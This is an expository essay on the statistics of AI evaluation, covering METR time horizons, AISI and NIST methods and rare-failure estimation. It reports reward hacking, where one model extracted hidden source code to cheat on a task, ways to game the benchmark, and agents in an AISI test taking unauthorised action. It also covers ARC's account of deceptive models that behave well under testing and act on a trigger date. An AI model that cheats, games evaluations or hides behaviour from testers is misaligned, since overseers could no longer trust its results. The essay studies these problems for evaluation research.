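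GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the six years between them, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. If that rate continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about mid-2029. METR chose a month partly because it could not rule out that a system with that horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm.

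An error in the doubling time would change this forecast much more than an error in the horizons themselves. If every horizon were really half as long as METR thought, the one-month date would come one doubling later, or about seven months. But the forecast needs eight doublings from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, so if each doubling took twice as long, the date would come nearly five years later.

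METR also used the horizon to assess individual models. In late 2025 it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk step along the existing trend, unlikely to automate AI research or to spread copies of itself outside human control. The range is wide, but even its upper end is under six hours, so the imprecision probably made little difference to that conclusion.

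### What stronger models exposed

By January 2026 the suite was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. METR (2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest.

The new suite also changed METR's earlier estimates. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. This is another instance of the sampling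 problem, since a horizon describes performance on a pool of tasks that nobody has defined.

In March METR (2026) reported a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The slope matters this much because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. A strong model has few results near its 50% point, so its results on shorter tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR experimentally altered the model's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours. The model's occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened its curve and moved the crossing point towards longer tasks. Because better results can lower the estimate,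 horizons near the upper end of the scale need careful interpretation.

A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained on them. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025. Since the tasks' topics were public, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally.

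On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The next problem had nothing to do with the length of tasks. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

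| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failure** (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discard** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as success** | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks. More tasks would narrow these ranges but would not settle which row to use. A model that cheats might have been unable to solve the task honestly, or might just have found a quicker way, and its score does not show which.

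METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In mid-August 2026 the May entry was still the latest in METR's record, and no newer horizon appears to have followed by early October.

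### BRIDGE and the cost of timing people

METR's method needs human timings for every new set of tasks, and timing people on long tasks is expensive. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict the human times instead. Most of the team worked at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, or at McGill University.

They collected the successes and failures of many models on METR's original 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks. No model had attempted every task, and about half of the possible results were missing. They fitted the two-parameter item response model to the available results, which gave each task a difficulty without using human times. For METR's tasks, they plotted this difficulty against the logarithm of the human time, and a straight line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26, so a task three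 units harder than a ten-minute task should take a person nearly two hours.

The line can then convert difficulty into time for tasks nobody has timed. Liu and colleagues tested these conversions on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with known fastest human solution times. About 92% of the predictions were between half and double the recorded time, and they were more accurate than estimates from two leading language models given the task descriptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that annotators had sorted into broad time bands, the predicted times rose from band to band, as expected.

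Liu and colleagues also estimated that the horizon of the best models doubles about every six months, and described this as independent validation of METR's trend. The estimate is less independent than that suggests, because METR's human times calibrate the scale and METR's tasks supply part of the data on the models. The team also used METR's exponential trend to argue that the line should be straight, although the fit is an observation and could have been poor.

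The estimated horizons agree less closely than their growth rates. BRIDGE estimates a horizon of roughly two hours for the best model and ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro. METR estimated nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 on the original suite.

The R² of 0.81 may also overstate how well the method works. Of METR's 170 tasks, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, and the others take between a minute and 30 hours. Much of the fit could come from the contrast between these two groups, which any sensible measure of difficulty would capture. On Cybench, where the tasks are more alike, R² was only 0.45.

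BRIDGE cannot remove METR's ceiling either. If every model fails a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard, so Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of Cybench. METR needs those tasks to measure stronger models.

### Is human time what makes a task hard?

The time a task takes a person might be the wrong attribute to measure, however accurately METR times its contractors. A computer may easily do a calculation that takes a person an hour, yet fail at a task that a person can do by glancing at a screen.

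There is good evidence for this objection, much of it from METR. Kwa and colleagues took real problems from one of their own code repositories. The easiest was to write simple comments in ten files. It took the code's maintainers less than five minutes, but none of three AI models managed it in about 30 attempts. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours, but it always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed another third, rather than having an even chance on each. Something other than length therefore separated the two groups. On tasks that require using a computer by sight, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

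METR first replies that it matters whose time one uses. A contractor needed an hour and a half for those comments because he didn't know the code. The models did about as well on the repository problems as contractors' times would predict. METR therefore compares a model to a new hire or a freelancer, not to an experienced employee. This is reasonable, but it rests on very few problems and makes the length of a task depend on who does it.

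Its second reply is that the trend holds even if the scale is crude. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness", features of real work such as unclear feedback or mistakes that cannot be undone. For tasks of a given length, each extra point on the 16-point scale lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But on tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's lead authors wrote that people overstate how precise horizons are. He still stood by the long-run growth rate, which he called one of the most important numbers to estimate. He also mentioned SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs on which OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success, and said he did not know why.

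The second reply is a better defence of the forecast than of the scale. METR's unit is sounder than the levels of Zhou and colleagues in one respect, since two hours is twice one hour. But those hours measure human labour, so a model with a two-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as able as one with a one-hour horizon. In its March note, METR concedes that human time is a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model.

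### What prompted the work, and what held

METR wanted the time horizon for a practical purpose, to forecast when models might become dangerous. But the original paper's timetable didn't depend on a release decision, so the team had more freedom than a tester usually has. The mathematics came from item response theory, which grew largely out of earlier testing programmes.

The donors had paid for new methods as well as tests, but the team stopped once it had met its purpose. The lead author wrote that they did "the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result", because tasks and timings were so expensive. In another reply, to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author gave the same reason for the small number of tasks. This was sensible for a forecast, but it left the suite with little room to measure stronger models. The same organisation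 now has to fix the scale while testing new models, each of which takes at least a week or two. As of March, it had not fitted a model that separates a task's difficulty for AI from the time it takes a person.

Liu and colleagues received funding from the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, the Montreal research consortium IVADO and the Gemini Academic Program, and computing from Mila and a Canadian research alliance. The funding did not require them to do any testing. They could estimate difficulty separately from human time, but they needed METR's published data to connect the two.

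The most general result so far is that tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for models, with difficulty rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time. The time horizon has also grown exponentially in every other field METR has reported on, but the rate varies. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the SWE-bench annotators underestimated how long the easiest repairs take.

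## Statistical methods built inside government testing institutes

METR depends on donors, but governments also employ testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which scored DARPA's speech tests, have both published statistical methods for AI evaluation, almost all of them borrowed from other fields. AISI's testing also showed that a model's score and the apparent pace of AI progress depend on how much computing power the tester lets the model use, a problem the borrowed methods don't solve.

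### A measurement team among testers

The British government set up AISI in November 2023. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute informs officials about AI risks, turns its findings into international standards, and tests advanced models for the companies that develop them. Most of its risk research concerns particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and crime. Its Science of Evaluation team works on measurement for all of them. This research is use-inspired by design, because the team has to make the results "accurate, robust, and useful in decision making".

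### How HiBayES handles small samples

In an agent test, a model uses software tools to carry out a long task. Each attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, so testers often have only a few attempts at each task. The results are noisy, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They are also nested, with attempts grouped by task and tasks grouped by subject, and results from the same task or subject tend to be alike.

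Luettgau, Coppock and three colleagues at AISI (2025) proposed analysing AI evaluation data with hierarchical Bayesian models in *HiBayES*. A hierarchical model assumes that the success rates of tasks in a group vary around a group average. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst also states a prior, a description of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and the software combines it with the results.

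Suppose a group of hacking tasks has an average success rate *p* of 50%, and the rates for individual tasks typically differ from it by about 22 percentage points. If a model succeeds in *s* of *n* attempts at one task, the estimate for that task is

(s + φp) / (n + φ)

Here φ works like a number of imaginary attempts that succeed at the group's average rate. A spread of 22 points corresponds to φ = 4, which gives these estimates:

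| Result on the task | Plain success rate | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **3 of 3** | 100% | 71% |
| **0 of 2** | 0% | 33% |
| **6 of 10** | 60% | 57% |
| **30 of 30** | 100% | 94% |

The estimates for tasks with few attempts move furthest towards 50%. For the first task, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 3) = 0, which would mean that three successes prove the model never fails. The hierarchical model gives a 95% range of 36% to 96%, which reflects the uncertainty after three attempts much better. In a real analysis, the software estimates *p* and φ from all the tasks together, and its ranges also include the uncertainty about both.

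This pull towards the average reduces error across a group of similar tasks, but it can increase the error for an unusual one. If a model is much better at one dangerous task than at the others, an estimate based on its first few successes will understate its ability.

The pull also depends on how much the tasks differ. Luettgau and colleagues tried their approach on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task and model. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. If every task had the same 50% success rate, ten identical results would occur on only one task in 512. The team therefore let each task have its own rate, which fitted the data better. But when tasks differ this much, φ is small, and the other tasks have little influence on each estimate. With φ = 0.5, for example, the estimate for three successes out of three is 93%.

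Luettgau and colleagues, citing a statistics textbook, say that hierarchical models stay stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where they consider conventional t-tests unreliable. Their own examples are much larger, with thousands of answers in two of them and 11,650 attempts in total on GAIA. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison of four methods, did examine small samples. It reports that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. This is encouraging, but an estimate can also be stable because the prior dominates it.

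In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The team's prior assumed that scores in different domains typically differ by only a few percentage points, but it had little effect because there were about 8,000 answers. If the model had answered only ten questions in each domain and got five right in one and eight in the other, the same prior would have made the two estimates almost equal. The team recommends checking what a prior implies before using it, which matters a great deal with so little data.

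The team's proposed rule for comparing models is also risky with small samples. The rule treats two models as equivalent if one's 95% range lies entirely inside the other's. A range of 36% to 96% from three attempts would contain the range of almost any mediocre model, so the rule could classify two models as equivalent only because there is too little data to tell them apart. A more cautious approach is to report no statistics for small samples, as the software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does for fewer than 15 data points.

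### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

NIST does some of its work on AI evaluation through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2025 the US commerce secretary told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI also tests models, sometimes jointly with AISI.

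In February 2026 NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Both may have the same best estimate, such as 80%, but the uncertainty around each estimate differs.

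Suppose a tester asks *n* questions *r* times each. Let B be the variance between questions in the model's success rate, and W the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. The standard errors are

- benchmark accuracy: √(W / nr)
- generalised accuracy: √(B / n + W / nr)

Only the second formula includes B, because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. With 100 questions and ten answers to each, two models that both score 80% can have very different errors:

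| How the model scores 80% | Error in benchmark accuracy | Error in generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right on 80 questions, always wrong on 20** | 0 points | 4.0 points |
| **Right 80% of the time on every question** | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

Repeating the same questions gives the tester no new information about the first model, but for the second model repeats are as useful as new questions. A tester who asked each question only once would calculate an error of four points for both models and could not tell them apart.

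Two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard show a milder version of this difference. In NIST's *New Report*, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a penguin question than when they repeated an argument question, but their success varied more across the penguin questions.

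Keller and colleagues used generalised linear mixed models to separate these sources of variation. The simplest of these is Rasch's model plus the assumption that question difficulties follow a bell curve. The analyst estimates the curve's spread from the benchmark, then averages the AI model's predicted success over the whole curve to get its generalised accuracy.

The team applied this to 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The mixed models produced scores similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower ranges for generalised accuracy. The simplest method, which does not take advantage of repeated answers, gave the widest ranges, and these were unnecessarily wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a model can be better on GPQA-Diamond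 without good evidence that it is better at such questions in general.

The analysis also showed that the difficulty labels GPQA's question writers chose were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or different things may be hard for people and for models, which was also the objection to METR's use of human time.

A narrower range is an improvement only if the assumptions behind it hold. Keller and colleagues checked their method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer, and NIST says that it works when the model is "well specified". On real data, results can depend heavily on the choice of statistical model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used five methods to divide the variation in GAIA scores among its possible sources. A standard linear mixed model attributed 4% of the variation to the agent,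 as distinct from the language model and the task, while a Bayesian version of the same mixed model attributed 47% to it.

Better software also can't fix the sampling problem. GPQA's questions are not a random sample from a wider population, but the mixed model's results depend on treating them as one.

### Item response theory for safety tests

AISI researchers have also borrowed from mental testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, covering 5,255 questions and 192 language models. Its two lead authors were independent researchers, and its two senior authors worked at AISI. The team treated a safe response as a correct answer, so a model's "ability" is its tendency to respond in ways the benchmark counts as safe.

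The eight safety benchmarks measure more than one quality. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The team named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation with scores on a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A developer could therefore raise a model's scores on the two refusal tests by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

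The theory also shows which questions give the most information about a model's ability. A question's information is a²P(1 − P), where *a* is its discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing it. If *a* is 2, a question the model has a 50% chance of passing gives 1 unit of information, while one it has a 95% chance of passing gives only 0.19. By choosing each question based on the previous answers, the team could estimate scores on several benchmarks from about ten questions, cutting the number needed by 97% to 99%.

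The same approach can flag suspicious patterns, such as a model passing hard questions and failing easy ones. In the instructions for a test, the team told some models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious, either on one type of request or whenever a certain phrase appeared. A statistic designed to catch cheating by human test-takers identified at least 80% of these cases. It also flagged about 10% of normal models, by design. If 10 of 1,000 models behaved this way, a tester would catch about eight of them and get 99 false alarms. The statistic could help testers choose models for closer inspection, but a flag alone would be poor evidence of deception. A model that plans its own deception might also be harder to catch than one that follows an instruction.

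The researchers had to adapt the theory because they had far more questions than models, whereas an exam board has thousands of candidates. When they split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately, the questions that seemed to discriminate best in one half often did much worse in the other. On one benchmark, the 25 best questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Priors that made extreme values less plausible raised this to 68%. This result is useful to anyone applying the theory to AI, though statisticians have long used priors for this purpose.

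### What a limit on computing hides

A tester who runs a model on a long task has to set a stopping point, usually a maximum number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, reported in early 2026 that recent models solved more hacking tasks when they had larger token limits. AISI's Science of Evaluation team then looked for the same effect in other subjects.

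McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 30 million tokens per attempt. They ran each model ten times on each task, and in half of the runs they told it whether each answer was correct. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When its working grew too long, it replaced the earlier part with a summary. This table shows the average gain from raising a typical published limit:

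| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanity's Last Exam** (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| **FrontierMath** (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| **TerminalBench** (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| **HealthBench** (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

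The effect of using more tokens is large on two benchmarks, although the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, hundreds of times more tokens made almost no difference. The gains in software are small partly because the starting point there is already millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the July 2026 summary for a wider audience, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a software gain of about 25%.

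The scoring is also lenient. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, even when the model had no way to identify which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether its answer was right, but only nine when it wasn't. The higher figure may be realistic for cyberattacks, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but less so for hard chemistry questions, because the person asking rarely has an answer key.

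The token limit also affects the measured pace of progress. AISI estimated 80% time horizons, like METR's, on its hacking tasks. For the best models, the horizon rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend across models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the horizon doubled every four months at the lower limit, it would double every two and a half months at the higher one. Each rate describes progress under a particular limit, so neither is the true rate.

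AISI's explanation is that tasks that take people longer also require more tokens, so a fixed token limit will cut off the longest tasks first. It found this relationship across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. How steeply tokens rise with human time is less clear. AISI gives an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, which would mean that an hour-long task needs at most about 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions, which suggests a much steeper rise. AISI had still not published the detailed results in July.

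### Are these results foundational?

Both institutes took their statistical methods from earlier work. Generalised linear models date from 1972, and the statistic for suspicious answers from 1985. The psychologist Herbert Clark made NIST's main distinction in 1973, when he criticised researchers for testing people on a few words and drawing conclusions about the whole language. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* advised language-processing researchers on hierarchical Bayesian models in 2019, six years before HiBayES. AISI's *HiBayES* acknowledges that the framework draws on statistical practice in the natural and social sciences, and NIST calls mixed models "an established technique in other fields".

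The sceptic is right about HiBayES and AI 800-3, which resemble the "background research" that Bush's committee wanted government laboratories to do. Both are valuable because many evaluators still publish scores without error margins, but neither adds a general idea about measurement. They are evidence that testing institutes are good at finding and adapting theory that others developed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* supports much the same conclusion. Its three factors are a new finding, but they describe eight benchmarks and may not hold for others.

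The study of computing limits better supports the expectation that testing will produce general science. Its question came from AISI's hacking tests, and its answer also held for some other subjects and for METR's tasks. The testers also had access that an outside theorist would struggle to get. Anthropic gave AISI a version of Claude Mythos Preview to evaluate, so the team could include its hacking results. Access to full test records also helps. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 of them and found faulty tools and refusals that could distort scores.

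Others had considered the problem before. McFadyen and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 on getting better answers by spending more computing on each question, and psychometricians have long distinguished tests of speed from tests in which everyone has time to finish. AISI's contribution was to show that, by cutting off long tasks, the limit changes the measured trend as well as individual scores.

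METR (2026) reached a similar view in a July note, arguing that a measure of ability must account for spending whenever more spending raises the score a lot. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) likewise defines a success rate as a property of the model together with its tasks, information, software and budget. Reporting ability as a curve over computing could therefore become a foundational result, but it still lacks a theory that predicts the curve. AISI lists as an open question whether testers can estimate performance at a high limit from cheaper runs. A statistician with no models to test could work on this kind of problem.

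### Testing time and research time

Neither institute appears to have published how its staff divide their time between testing and research, so there is no direct measure of crowding out. AISI's publications show only that methods research has continued alongside testing. AISI published HiBayES in May 2025 and a framework for checking automated graders that summer. Between late July and late September 2026, it released a tool for deciding when a test has run long enough, and also had to investigate an incident in which AI agents in one of its tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

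Harry Coppock and Cozmin Ududec, who co-wrote HiBayES, also worked on the computing study a year later, so at least some of the measurement staff kept working on measurement. CAISI may be less exposed to the problem because writing measurement guidelines is one of its official duties, whereas general research at AISI has to be justified by improvements to the tests.

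## Two approaches to estimating rare model failures

Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of queries, the expected number of failures is np, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000** (a test) | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| **1 million** | 1 | 37% |
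| **1 billion** (a day's use of a popular model) | 1,000 | Practically zero |

A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 queries can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the true rate here. She would need about three million answers without a failure to lower that limit to one in a million. The hierarchical models that AISI uses for small samples don't help much, because with no failures in the data the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

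Two groups have tried to estimate such rates without running millions of tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on AI safety theory, wants to detect failures that no tester could trigger. Its best results so far are for untrained networks. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to predict how a model would behave when it went from a small test to mass use. Their method gives rough forecasts for commercial models but assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did.

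### ARC's experiments on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a very simple version of the problem. Their language models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness was in the input. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words. A "failure" occurred when the model chose one particular token next. For each of eight kinds of input, the team picked 256 target tokens whose true probabilities, found by extensive sampling, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs of the model.

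One approach was importance sampling, which makes the failure more common in the test and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model fails whenever a query contains a certain word, and one query in a million does. A tester puts the word into half of her 1,000 test queries and sees 500 failures. The word is 500,000 times more common in her test than in real use, so she counts each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. That gives 0.001 failures in 1,000 queries, or one in a million, which is the true rate.

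Suppose a second word, ten times as common, also makes the model fail, and the tester doesn't know about it. The true rate is 11 in a million. In about 199 tests out of 200, none of her queries will contain the second word, and her estimate will be 11 times too low. In the remaining test it will be far too high. Importance sampling is therefore right on average over many tests, but a tester who runs only one will probably underestimate the failure rate.

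Wu and Hilton automated the search for inputs that trigger the target. One method calculated how much each input token raised the target's score, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, where tokens probably interact more.

Their other approach, activation extrapolation, uses only ordinary inputs and does not search for ones that cause failures. Just before a language model chooses a token, it represents the text as a list of numbers, called activations. Wu and Hilton recorded this list for each input and split it into two parts, one along a direction that makes the target token more likely and one containing the rest. They then combined every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, this gives over four billion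 combinations, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target token.

Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one input out of 10,000. The 65,000 real inputs will almost certainly include none in which both parts are unusual, but the artificial combinations will give an estimated rate of about one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

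Both kinds of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation overall. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the formula r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. Lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The methods often returned zero, which would score infinity, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the outputs using a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

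In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that a tester who needs such a method doesn't know the true probabilities. They propose a scoring rule that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also add a new kind of activation extrapolation that reaches a rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, it might keep the 10% of activations closest to producing the target and generate new ones from those, for nine rounds in total.

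When Parulekar and Liu penalised errors in both directions about equally, their method beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the people who will use the estimate consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

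### Why ARC preferred the method that did worse

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says the team did not try more advanced sampling methods because it was "ultimately more excited about activation extrapolation methods". Importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that make the model fail, which is sometimes infeasible. ARC's example is SHA-256, a standard procedure that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given string is infeasible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, by treating the outputs as random.

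ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing so that it can cause harm later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester could put that date into a prompt, but a more capable model might wait for a sign that testers cannot fake.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that even a model that hides dangerous behavior during tests would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its chance of doing something catastrophic in a test would be tiny, but still much higher than an honest model's. A method that could estimate tiny probabilities might tell the models apart without anyone seeing a catastrophe. A developer could also train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this would amount to finding bad inputs and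 training on them, which developers already do.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowledge of a model's structure could help estimate rare failures. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but estimating the conditions separately would take only about three million.

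The weak point is the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. This might well happen in a deceptive model, because a single decision to cause harm could bring about all three. ARC responds that the estimator needs a detailed explanation of the model's structure, which would reveal such links. It hopes to build this explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself, but it has not shown that this is possible for large models.

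ARC has since turned to simpler networks. In 2025 it set out to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. It reached this goal in 2026 for wide networks with random weights, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports. The method starts with a description of the likely inputs and calculates, layer by layer, roughly how the activations will be distributed, without ever running the network on an input.

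On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the software. Its advantage was greater for rare events. Sampling with N inputs reveals almost nothing about probabilities well below 1/N, but with a similar amount of computation the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It does not yet work on trained networks, because training creates patterns that its approximations leave out. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder.

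The basic algorithm dates from 2022, but ARC says it found the crucial improvements only after it made its goal to beat random sampling. This is some evidence for giving theorists a measurable target, as DARPA did in AIQ's search for guarantees, although ARC chose its target itself.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a difference in scale: tests use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models answer billions every day. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to use a small test to forecast whether any query in a much larger set would make a model misbehave.

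A model that refuses a query once may still give a harmful answer to it one time in 10,000, so each query has its own failure probability. A tester can estimate this probability by running the same query many times. She can also calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token in it. This takes a single run, even when the probability is far below one in a million.

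Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probability in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the set grows. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two values below:

| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest failure probability** | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| **Source** | Test | Test | Forecast | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. More generally, if p is the highest failure probability among n queries, the pattern is

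−log p = C / nᵏ

where C and k are constants that the team estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Small errors in those constants matter. If the highest probability among the 1,000 test queries had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to about 1%.

The formula above comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many quantities tends to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that −log(−log p) follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They justify the assumption by analogy with the way models improve during training, and suggest that later work should test which distribution fits.

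The theory came partly from industry and partly from pure mathematics. L. H. C. Tippett was a statistician at the British Cotton Industry Research Association, where extremes mattered because a thread breaks at its weakest point. In 1928 he and Ronald Fisher derived the three curves. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet had found one of them a year earlier, and the Soviet mathematician Boris Gnedenko rigorously proved the general result in 1943. Anthropic's researchers, like the statisticians at AISI and NIST, borrowed decades-old theory.

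### How accurate the forecasts were

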